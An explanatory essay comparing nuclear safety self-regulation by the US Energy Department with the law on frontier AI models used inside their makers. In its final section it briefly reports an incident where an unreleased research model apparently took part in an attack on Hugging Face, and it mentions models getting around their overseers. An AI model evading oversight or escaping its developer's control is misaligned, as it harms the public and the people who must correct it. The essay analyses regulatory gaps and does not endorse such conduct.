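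Both limits apply to failures of the weapon's own parts, before it receives the "prearm" signal that prepares it for use. They don't cover an officer who sends that signal by mistake, or a president who orders an attack for a bad reason. Under a separate rule, if a blast starts at one point in the explosive, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed 1 in a million.

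The National Security Archive instead gives a yearly risk of 1 in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. The two figures are roughly consistent for normal conditions. If each of 10,000 warheads has a 1 in a billion chance of detonating during its lifetime, the chance that any of them does is 1 in 100,000, which over 20 years is about 1 in 2 million a year.

In 1972, Sandia found a way to meet the accident limit. It enclosed the firing circuits in a barrier that electricity could enter only through two "strong links". One closes when it receives a code from the operator, and the other when it senses the motion of a real flight. Tests suggest that a single link fails in fewer than one in 1,000 accidents, so two should both fail in fewer than one in a million. A "weak link" inside the barrier breaks in a fire before the strong links do, which disables the weapon.

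Sandia's design is a good answer to the Goldsboro accident because the two links respond to different things, so one cause is less likely to defeat both. But it also makes the weapon less reliable. If each link had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking when a crew needed it, about 1 weapon in 500 would fail.

### Who asked for safer weapons

Both insiders and outsiders contributed to the locks that President Kennedy ordered for weapons in Europe. Members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in 1960 and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very few Americans guarding them. Harold Agnew, a physicist who travelled with them, took the problem to Sandia, whose engineers built a lock that needed a code. Senior officers reasonably objected that a weapon might be unusable in a war if the lock failed or the code did not arrive, and Kennedy had to overrule them.

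The Navy kept its exception for much longer. In 1990 a submarine crew needed an outside order to launch its missiles but could still physically launch them without a code.

Sandia's engineers also pressed for safer bombs, warning in 1974 that some weapons on bombers ready for take-off might not be safe in a fire or crash. A wider review then found that nobody could predict how likely those weapons were to detonate in some kinds of accident. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement would be enough because no accidental detonation had happened yet. The rule of three shows why that reasoning is unsound. The Defense Department accepted the main recommendations in principle in 1979 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

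The SRAM-A missile, which bombers carried while they stood ready on runways, worried the engineers most. A fire during an engine drill might have scattered its plutonium or even caused a nuclear explosion. In May 1990 Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that all US weapons were now safe, but the directors of the three weapons laboratories gave evidence against this claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The defense secretary took the SRAM-A off alert in June, 16 years after the first warnings and a few weeks after they became public.

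The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, to review the whole arsenal. In their December 1990 report, they praised the "extreme care and high professionalism" of the armed services but found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least ten years. Only 52% of the weapons had the strong-link system, and the rest did not meet the limits Walske had set 22 years before. Only 25% had the newer explosive that is very unlikely to go off in a crash. Improved computer models had shown that some warheads were more likely to detonate accidentally than experts had believed.

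The Drell panel accepted that the custodians were competent and still thought the system needed repair. One reason it gave was a conflict of interest. The armed service that would use a weapon always chaired the two main groups that reviewed the weapon's safety, and most members usually reported to that service. By law, the chairman of another safety committee had to be an active officer. In 1990 he was a one-star admiral, and some members outranked him with two stars. The panel called this a threat to his career.

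The designers of the Navy's new Trident II missile had packed its warheads around a rocket motor that could explode, and in 1983 officials chose the older, more sensitive explosive for the warheads. The safer explosive was heavier, so using it would have meant weaker warheads, about 10% less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. Dahl thought experts had no special qualification to answer questions like whether an eighth warhead is worth the extra risk to people near a submarine base.

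The panel proposed "red teams" from outside the team that had developed a weapon to challenge its design. It also proposed an advisory committee that would report directly to the defense and energy secretaries, and it wanted designers to have to prove that a weapon was safe rather than making critics prove that it wasn't. None of this would have created an outside regulator, since both secretaries were responsible for the weapons.

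The two departments fixed a fault in nuclear artillery shells without outside pressure, and the panel praised them for acting quickly. But the engineers who understood the SRAM-A's danger had no power to take the missile off the bombers. They worked for the Energy Department's laboratories, which were outside the military chain of command but part of the secret nuclear weapons program. Their warnings had much more effect once Congress and newspapers knew about them.

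Most of the panel's concerns had gone away by the mid-1990s, largely because the government had retired the weapons involved, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. The armed forces had less use for these weapons after the Cold War, so retiring them no longer meant giving up much of "always".

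## The US Energy Department as regulator of its own nuclear sites

The engineers who warned about the SRAM-A missile worked in the laboratories of the Energy Department (DOE), which writes and enforces most of the nuclear safety rules for its own sites. The department and its predecessors have done this since the 1940s, so these sites are probably the longest-running trial of an expert operator regulating itself.

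### How civilian reactors got a regulator and bomb plants did not

Until January 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and licensed private companies' reactors. Critics complained that an agency responsible for promoting reactors would regulate them too leniently. Congress agreed and split the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of commercial reactors and had no duty to promote them. The weapons plants and laboratories went to a second agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

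The critics' complaint also applied to the weapons plants, since the officials who had to deliver warheads on time also decided whether the plants were safe. Congress still left the plants exempt from outside regulation. Offenhauer (2009), in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, explains that the urgency of the arms race had legitimised secrecy and the habit of putting production before safety. That reason has nothing to do with competence, and the department had already had the exemption for years when it told GAO in 1981 that it was competent enough to run its plants safely.

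### What came out in the 1980s

In late 1984, people living near Fernald, a uranium plant in Ohio, learned that it had been releasing uranium dust and that some local wells contained uranium. The Energy Department had known about the wells for about three years. The neighbours sued the contractor that ran the plant, and in 1989 the department paid the $78 million settlement. In 1986, the department released about 19,000 pages of records on Hanford, a plutonium site in Washington State. The records showed that Hanford had put large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air in the 1940s and 1950s.

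On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, the plant near Denver that made plutonium cores for warheads. They suspected hazardous-waste crimes. Rockwell International, the contractor in charge, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. The fine was a record for a hazardous-waste case, but reportedly less than the bonuses Rockwell had earned for running the plant. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although members of the grand jury wanted to indict several, including Energy Department employees.

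The raid counts against the argument from competence because the department already knew about problems at Rocky Flats. One of its officials had written in 1986 that some waste facilities there were illegal, and the plant kept running. The agents who acted worked for other agencies and enforced ordinary pollution laws. A court had ruled only five years before the raid that the main hazardous waste law applied to the department's weapons sites at all.

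In the department's defence, much of the contamination dates from before modern environmental law, when private factories also dumped waste carelessly. Externally regulated civilian plants had failures too, including Three Mile Island. But the public learned of that accident the day it happened, while people living near Hanford waited more than thirty years to learn of the contamination there.

### A board that can advise but not order

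Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, before the raid, as an independent agency with five expert members appointed by the president. Offenhauer describes it as a compromise. The Chernobyl disaster and the news from the weapons plants had convinced most lawmakers that someone outside the department should watch it, but many also feared that a full regulator could hold up warhead production in the name of safety, which they called "unilateral disarmament".

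The Board has much weaker powers than the NRC:

| Power | NRC, over a commercial reactor | Safety Board, over a weapons site |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the site and question staff | Yes | Yes |
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes |
| Grant or refuse a licence | Yes | No |
| Set binding safety rules | Yes | No |
| Fine the operator | Yes | No |
| Order a shutdown | Yes | No |

The Board's main tool is the formal recommendation. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one and write a plan for carrying out whatever he accepts. The public can comment on both the recommendation and the secretary's reply. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health, it must also tell the president. It can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas. It oversees ten active sites but not the Navy's reactors.

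In 1990, a federal appeals court ruled that the Board "does considerably more than merely offer advice" because it forces public decisions about safety. The Board had argued that it only gave advice, which would have exempted it from the law on open records.

By March 2000, the Board had issued 41 sets of recommendations with 194 parts, according to *External Safety Regulation of Department of Energy Defense Nuclear Facilities* (Conway, Eggenberger and colleagues, 2000). The secretary had accepted the first 40 sets, apart from two parts that the Board was reconsidering. One of these recommendations, from 1993, led to the first department-wide programme for checking that technical staff were qualified. The department therefore had no such programme in 1981, when it claimed to be competent.

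Counting accepted recommendations tends to overstate the board's success. A secretary can accept a recommendation and then do little about it, and a board that can only advise has a reason to avoid recommendations the secretary will refuse. Even so, the qualification programme was a real improvement, and the department made it without a lawsuit or a fine.

### The promise of outside regulation

For a few years in the 1990s, the department's leaders agreed that it should stop regulating itself. They promised in 1993 to accept outside regulation of worker safety, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998). In 1996, they endorsed a plan to phase out self-regulation over ten years. The NRC would have taken over nuclear safety, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects ordinary workplaces, would have regulated worker safety.

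In late 1997, the department changed course. Instead of asking Congress for a law, it started a two-year pilot in which the NRC would simulate regulation at six to ten sites. GAO objected that the pilot could not show whether outside regulation would work across the department, because officials had chosen no high-risk, complex or defence facilities for it. After the pilots, the NRC was willing to take on more sites, but the department decided that the benefits did not justify the cost and dropped the idea of outside regulation in 1999.

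The Board was also against bringing in the NRC. Congress had asked for its opinion, and in a 1998 report it found no good argument for more outside regulation on grounds of either safety or cost. Conway and colleagues, who were the Board's five members, repeated its case to a House subcommittee in 2000:

- Safety had already improved, without the court battles that formal regulation often brings.
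- Another agency in Washington would not make the public trust the department. Trust comes from good work and from openness with local people.
- Contractors do the actual work, so the department already acts as their regulator and can shut a site down.
- A regulator might interfere with national security.
- The NRC would need 1,100 to 1,600 more staff and $150 million to $200 million more a year. The department put its own costs at between $3.9 billion and $7.4 billion.

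The best of these arguments is that a federal official who inspects a contractor's work is more independent than a manager who inspects his own. But the department is also the contractor's customer, and at Rocky Flats it tolerated illegal waste storage while paying the contractor bonuses for running the plant.

The department estimated that outside regulation would cost it $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion in the first five years, or about 2% of its budget at the time. Cleaning up Rocky Flats alone eventually cost about $7 billion. A regulator would have prevented only some of that damage, and perhaps not much, because a lot of it was already decades old. The department that made the estimate would have lost its authority, and the Board also had an interest in the outcome because the plan it was criticising would have merged its staff into the NRC.

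The Board was probably right that it had made the plants safer. But it had done so with secretaries who chose to cooperate, and it had little legal recourse if a secretary stopped cooperating.

### Order 140.1

In 1996, the department and the Board jointly wrote a manual on how the department's staff should deal with the Board. The department replaced the manual with Order 140.1 in May 2018. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), the department used some of the Board's comments but did not collaborate with the Board on the order.

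GAO found that the order restricted the Board's access to information in ways the law did not allow. The order also conflicted with a long-standing practice of letting Board staff attend certain meetings at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. The Board's chairman complained that the order left workers at the sites outside the Board's oversight. At a hearing that August, Board staff testified that they had already had trouble getting information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico (Insurance Journal, 2018).

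The department said that the old manual had blurred the line between its own role as owner and regulator and the Board's role as adviser. It denied that the order would hinder the Board's work. The department was right that the Board's legal role is only to advise. But losing access to information weakens an adviser more than a regulator, because a regulator such as the NRC can refuse a licence until a company answers its questions, and the Board has no such power.

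Congress sided with the Board in December 2019, changing the law to make clear that the Board should protect workers too and to clarify when the secretary may refuse it access. The department replaced the order in June 2020. A few months later, GAO warned that the department could still interpret the new law to shut the Board out. It recommended a written agreement, which the department and the Board signed in February 2022. This seemed to settle the matter for a time. The department refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 28*, and DNFSB (2025) had no refusals to report for the first half of 2025.

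### The Board in 2026

In July 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Congress that its problems with access were the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026). In the first half of the year, the department had explicitly refused eight of its requests and left many others unanswered. Several of the refused requests were for meetings or reports that the department had shared for years.

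Some of the refusals followed a March 10 memo in which senior department officials claimed that the secretary may keep the Board away from anything he considers outside its jurisdiction. In a letter that the secretary had not answered by July, the Board replied that the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the *Board* considers necessary. The Board wrote that he can refuse only people who lack a security clearance or do not need the information for their work (DNFSB (2026)).

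The department gave reasons for most of its refusals, such as that the material was still in draft, was meant only for internal use, or concerned buildings with no nuclear work in them. Officials may well speak less freely with an outsider on the call, and the Board has no reason to inspect non-nuclear buildings. But the department now blacks out whatever it considers irrelevant in certain reports before sending them. The Board can't check whether the missing passages were irrelevant, much as the widows in *Reynolds* couldn't check the Air Force's claim of secrecy.

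The Board's staff wanted to review the electrical testers that workers at Pantex use on nuclear weapons, because a faulty tester could send stray current into a bomb. In March, the department paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. This refusal was especially hard to justify because Congress had put the assembly and disassembly of weapons within that jurisdiction in 1991.

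The Board also lost its quorum in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired, and the acting chairman left later that year (ANS's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*). By August 2026, only one of its five seats was filled, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). Without a quorum, the Board cannot issue formal recommendations, the only thing the secretary must answer in this detailed way. Nuclear-news criticized presidents of both parties for leaving seats empty.

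The Board's staff kept inspecting sites, but the public learned less about what they found. In July, the Board suspended publication of many of its routine safety reports (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, 2026). In late November, the Board still lacked full access to the department's Nevada site, according to Neugeboren (*Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026).

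### An earthquake risk that nobody has measured

Nevada is also the subject of one of the Board's most serious open warnings. Scientists there run "subcritical" experiments about 1,000 feet underground, setting off ordinary explosives next to plutonium or similar material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Geological faults run through the tunnels. The site's operators have known about them since at least 1989, but the Board pointed out in 2024 that nobody had worked out whether the faults could still move in an earthquake.

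The Board's engineers fear that shaking could knock equipment onto an experiment outside its container and set it off. The explosion could release radioactive material and threaten workers and nearby communities. Displaced rock suggests that past movement along the faults may have reached 17 feet or more. The department replied in December 2024 that it was planning to study the faults. According to Nuclear Power Daily, the department had taken no substantive action by the time Board staff described the problem to a meeting of earthquake scientists in 2026.

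The faults may be harmless. The department says they do not meet the criteria for the national list of faults that have moved in the past 1.6 million years. But earlier surveys did not establish how old the faults are, so their absence from the list is weak evidence that they are harmless. The department also plans to enlarge the laboratory and run experiments more often.

### Fewer people to watch the contractors

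When the Board argued in 2000 that the department acts as the contractors' regulator, it assumed that the department had enough staff to watch them. The branch that runs the weapons programme had 1,991 federal employees in early fiscal 2025 and 1,755 in early 2026, a fall of nearly 12%, while its workload reached its highest level since the Cold War (Defense Daily, citing GAO).

Federal staff at Hanford fell from 305 to 209 in one year, according to Cary, in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*. (Those figures give a loss of 31%, not the 37% in the headline.) These employees oversee a clean-up involving about 13,000 workers, most of them contractors, and 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. Someone who has worked there for several years can still count as new, and some project directors need up to ten years to qualify fully. GAO found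 59 vacancies in posts key to safety across the department's clean-up programme.

Officials told GAO that the vacancies had not yet forced any work to stop. This is only mildly reassuring, because work can continue with fewer inspectors checking it.

### Private reactors under the department's authority

While its own staff was shrinking, the department took on a new group of operators. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to create a Reactor Pilot Program and aim for three experimental reactors to go *critical* by July 4, 2026. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, as it does in normal operation. In August 2025, the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies, most of which were young and had never run a reactor.

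These companies would normally need a licence from the NRC. But the department can authorise reactors under its own control or under substantial contracts with it, often for research, as the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone* explains. It cannot license commercial reactors. An exemption that Congress made for the government's own plants and laboratories therefore covered start-ups that hoped to sell reactors. They qualified because of their relationship with the department, although they lacked its laboratories' decades of experience.

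The department also rewrote its safety rules for them. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that officials had cut more than 750 pages from the department's orders, leaving about a third of the original. The new orders:

- cut hundreds of pages of security requirements;
- loosened protections for groundwater;
- raised the radiation dose to a worker that triggers an official accident investigation;
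- dropped the requirement for a designated engineer for each critical safety system;
- dropped the rule that operators must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit.

The department shared the new orders with the ten companies before the public knew they existed. Changes to federal regulations require public notice and comment, but the department can change its orders internally. It published the new orders in February 2026, after NPR reported on them and filed a request for their release (NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*).

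The Board had no better access than the public. It had asked for the energy secretary's memo on ending the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule by January 6 and still did not have it in late April, although journalists had reported on the memo in January.

The department said cutting unnecessary rules would help innovation "without jeopardizing safety", and that it had shared early copies to develop the rules with the companies. Regulators commonly consult the companies they regulate, but it is much less common for them to consult only those companies. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, thought the secrecy would damage public trust.

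Some of the cuts are easier to defend than the way the department made them. Shorter rules aren't necessarily less safe, and they can be clearer. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office under President Biden, agreed that the rule on keeping radiation doses low was worth reconsidering, because operators have often applied it too strictly. Other experts disagreed, and an open process would have let both sides argue their case before the department approved the orders.

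### Five reactors by August

The department met its target. DOE's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026) lists five companies whose reactors went critical under its authority that summer:

| Reactor | Company | Place | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | June 4 |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Emery County, Utah | June 18 |
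| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | June 30 |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | July 4 |
| Groves | Oklo | Lockhart, Texas | August 5 |

Unity belonged to a follow-up programme called the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, according to a department statement reprinted by tEDmag (2026), so the Pilot Program itself accounts for four reactors. Freedom Bunker (2026), a blog, counts seven new reactors for the year by adding two experiments at a government research centre in Nevada.

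The first test was a *zero-power* test, in which the chain reaction runs at such a low level that it produces almost no heat. DOE's *Department of Energy Celebrates First Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026) nevertheless claims that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely".

A zero-power test shows that the designers calculated the fuel's behaviour correctly and that the controls can start and stop the reaction. But it does not reproduce the cause of many of the worst reactor accidents, which is the heat a reactor keeps producing after it shuts down. In a reactor that has run for a long time, this heat is at first about 6.5% of full power, because the waste in the fuel is still decaying. At Three Mile Island and Fukushima, it damaged the fuel after the chain reaction had stopped.

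DOE's *Reactor Pilot Program Update* rates the Ward 250 reactor at about 250 kilowatts. Just after shutdown from a long run at full power, it would produce about 16 kilowatts of heat, as much as eight electric heaters. After a long test at 10 watts, it would produce less than one watt, so the test cannot show whether the cooling system could remove the heat produced after a long run at full power.

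These figures also partly support the department. A large commercial reactor would produce around 200 *megawatts* of heat just after shutdown, more than 10,000 times as much as Ward 250. An accident at a reactor as small as Ward 250 would probably do far less damage. This is a better argument for lighter rules than the test itself, though it becomes weaker as the reactors get larger.

Even a full year at full power would provide little evidence of how often the reactors have accidents. If all five ran for a year without one, the record would only rule out, by the rule of three and with 95% confidence, a rate above 0.6 accidents per reactor-year. The NRC's goal is severe core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Showing from a clean record that the reactors meet this goal would take about 30,000 reactor-years, or 6,000 years for five reactors. This calculation also treats five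 different designs as one, although a good record for Groves is very weak evidence about Aalo-X.

Engineers therefore have to judge these reactors from tests of their parts, analysis of what could go wrong, and experience with similar designs. The department's reviewers considered such evidence before they authorised the reactors, and their review is better evidence of safety than a successful start-up. But the president had set a deadline, and the department had promised to meet it. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position when Congress broke it up.

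The next stage will be a harder test of both the reactors and the reviewers. In November 2026, Oklo (2026) announced that the department had cleared Groves for unrestricted operation. The Vanguard USA could find no announcement from the department itself (*DOE Clears Oklo's Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations*, 2026). According to Freedom Bunker, Antares has already taken Mark-0 apart to make room for a successor, which it plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

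### When the NRC borrows the department's evidence

A company that wants to sell one of these reactors still needs an NRC licence. In October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse analysis and test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Defense Department has authorised (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). In November, it issued guidance on how to apply.

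There is a good case for the rule, because repeating a sound experiment wastes money and adds no new knowledge. Applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and explain how the earlier results apply to their design. The NRC received nearly 140 comments, some from people who feared that it would stop reviewing applications independently. It replied that the rule does not allow this.

Two reviews protect the public best if they fail independently. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the Energy Department's reviewers miss one design flaw in ten, and that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewers who start from scratch also miss one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one flaw in 100 gets past both. If the NRC instead accepts the department's analysis for half of the possible flaws, about one in 18 gets past both, more than five times as many. Sharing an analysis can therefore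 lead to a common-cause failure, in which both reviews miss a flaw for the same reason, even when both agencies employ good people.

The danger is much smaller if the NRC reuses the department's measurements but does its own analysis. A temperature reading from a test is the same whoever collected it, but the department's judgement that a cooling system is adequate depends on its own standards, which it has just loosened for these reactors.

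The NRC will need experienced staff to do its own analysis, and it has been losing them. Bradley Crowell, one of its commissioners, told Congress in May that the people who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

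## What AI law asks of public products, in-house models and military systems

A start-up can run a reactor without an NRC licence if the Energy Department authorises it. The same frontier AI model can likewise be subject to binding safety duties when its maker sells it to the public, disputed duties when only the maker's staff use it, and hardly any outside duties when an army uses it.

| Who uses the model | European Union | United States |
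|---|---|---|
| The public | The maker must test it, secure it and report serious incidents | In California, the maker must publish a safety plan and a report on each new model |
| Only the maker's staff | Lawyers disagree about whether the same duties apply | In California, the plan must cover in-house use, and the maker sends the state confidential summaries of the risk |
| An armed force | The EU's AI law does not cover military use | The Defense Department applies its own rules |

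Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU law, so in the United States the states have done most of the legislating.

### When a model becomes a product

European product law mostly begins when a company places something on the market. A toy maker can build unsafe prototypes because its duties start when it first supplies a toy to someone else. This works because a prototype in a workshop can't hurt many people outside it. But an AI model can do work and cause damage while running on its maker's own computers. Kwon and Casper blame much of the legal uncertainty on assumptions inherited from product law, such as that companies finish developing a product before anyone relies on it.

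The EU AI Act treats models and systems differently. A *general-purpose AI model* is a trained network that can do many kinds of tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT. An *AI system* is something people can use, such as a chatbot or a coding tool, and it usually combines a model with other software. Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place either on the EU market. It also covers companies that "put into service" a system, but it does not mention putting a *model* into service, and most of the dispute about in-house use comes from that omission.

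Once a general-purpose model is on the market, its maker must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test them for weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect them from hackers (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

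The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its first enforcement step, on August 29, was to send binding requests for information, some of them about how companies secure and monitor their models (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

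According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that the duties apply throughout a model's life, starting with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training. On that view, a company that plans to sell a model has these duties even while only its staff use it. It is less clear whether they apply to a model the company never sells.

### A model that never goes on sale

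The fullest argument that the Act covers such models comes from Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. It goes roughly like this:

1. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it for first use, and the Act's definition includes supply "for own use in the Union".
2. A model can do little useful work in-house until engineers build it into a system, for example by giving it tools to edit and run code.
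3. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, counts as having placed the model on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even though nobody outside the company can buy the model.

Pistillo adds that the alternative would be perverse, because the Act would then cover in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

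The main objection comes from another part of Recital 97, which provides that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes, those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and nobody's rights are affected. The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* concludes that the Act generally does not cover purely internal models that meet these conditions. Pistillo quotes this part of the recital only in a footnote and does not answer the objection.

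Much therefore depends on what counts as "essential". Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. An in-house model that writes most of the code for a company's next product is hard to call inessential, though the company could reply that its engineers managed without it two years ago. A model that only summarises meeting minutes would be much easier to exempt.

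Both sides also rely on a recital, an explanatory passage that can help judges interpret a law but can't override its articles. The articles are less helpful. "Making available on the market" means supplying something for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's guidance lists use for internal processes as one example of placing a model on the market (Freshfields). Pistillo accepts that applying the phrase to a company's use of its own model strains its ordinary meaning. That reading would also leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

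The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face made the question more urgent, because OpenAI found that a research model it had never released played the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, responded in September that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. This is a sensible warning but not a settled rule. The attack also exposes a weakness in any exemption for "purely internal" use, because a company can sincerely intend to keep a model inside its own network and fail.

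Geography also limits the argument for coverage. A company's "own use" counts only if it happens in the EU, and most frontier developers are American. Articles 2(1)(b) and 2(1)(c) reach further, covering anyone in the EU who uses an AI system and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an AI research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff.

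But those two provisions concern systems, and the Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. The list of high-risk uses in National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* does not include AI research. In July 2026, EU legislators postponed most of the high-risk duties until at least December 2027 but left the Act's core requirements unchanged. The Act may therefore require very little of an in-house research system within its scope, unless the duties for models also apply.

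### Where research ends

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

The exemption in Article 2(6) is narrow because scientific research must be the system's sole purpose. A general model that helps with experiments and also writes code for a product has more than one purpose. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which can lose its exemption once the system goes into service.

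To separate scientific from product-oriented work, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it would be scientific, while a system that looks for ways to get more training out of the same chips would be product-oriented.

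The chemicals law's limit on quantity is attractive because it restricts how much damage an experiment can do, whoever runs it. Such a limit is harder to apply to AI because, as Pistillo points out, some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as with CERN's particle collider, and a discovery made for its own sake may end up in the next commercial model.

How long the exemption in Article 2(8) lasts depends on the earlier dispute over whether in-house use counts as putting a system into service. If it does, the exemption ends when staff start relying on the system. If it doesn't, a company could describe a model's entire working life as development. Engineers who test a coding tool by letting it fix real faults are also using it, so there may be no day when testing stops and use begins.

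### California, New York and Illinois

Three states avoid much of this difficulty because their laws mention in-house use. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also review their safeguards before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from in-house use.

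New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same wording and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew their registration there every two years. California has no register, so its officials have to work out which companies its law covers. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

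Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, but the law was not yet in force that July. From January 2028, it will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans.

None of these laws sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. A company in California could publish a weak plan, follow it and still comply with the law. Even the Illinois auditors will check only whether a company follows its plan, not whether the plan is adequate. New York's regulator will be able to issue more detailed rules, which could specify what companies' reports must contain.

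In California the summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, where one AI science adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but lawmakers dropped that provision after companies objected. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so Transformer slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that developers can write more or less whatever they want. But an adviser who sees only a summary would struggle to notice a false statement in it.

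The duty to report accidents is also limited by a strict definition of a critical safety incident. Developers have 15 days to report one in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger. But in California, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought the Hugging Face attack, one of the best-known AI accidents so far, would not have qualified under any of the three state laws. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable under the EU Act, though future incidents may not be.

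### What regulators can't see

Kwon and Casper compared the EU and state rules with a bill that two US senators introduced in 2025 and found three gaps in how they handle in-house use.

One problem is unclear scope. In Europe, people dispute what counts as putting a model into service. The California and New York laws don't define "extensive" use, which could mean many employees, many hours, or a few employees who let a model run the company's most important experiments. A different problem is that the federal bill would forbid companies to deploy a model that breaks its rules but defines deployment as giving access to outsiders, so the ban would never apply to a model that stays in-house.

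Another gap is that the rules rely on assessments at particular moments, although in-house models can change every day. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. Under the state laws, the company decides which changes are big enough to disclose. Suppose 40 small updates each make a model 2% better at some dangerous task. Together they make it more than twice as good, even though no single update looks important.

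Europe's voluntary code of practice for AI companies does better here, because it calls for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change rather than on a fixed schedule. But companies still decide for themselves whether a change is material.

The last gap, which may be the most serious, is a lack of information. Officials often need to know that a powerful model exists before they can ask about it, and a model used only inside the company gives them no reason to ask. The federal bill would let the Energy Department demand a company's code, training data and trained model, but the department would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register identifies developers but not the models they run in-house. In Europe, companies that follow the code send regulators a detailed report on each model they put on the market, but for purely in-house models they mainly send a general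 description of their safety procedures.

Nuclear regulators are in a much better position because the NRC's inspectors at commercial reactors can look at instruments and logbooks themselves. An official who reads only the company's summary is closer to the judge in *Reynolds*, who never saw the accident report.

### The case for lighter treatment

Companies have practical reasons for giving their staff models with fewer safeguards. Safety researchers need a model that will attempt dangerous tasks, because they can't measure how much information it could provide about pathogens if it refuses every question about them. Engineers also get more done with a model that can change code and start training runs without waiting for permission. If lawmakers treated each experiment like a product launch, they could slow the search for dangers before release.

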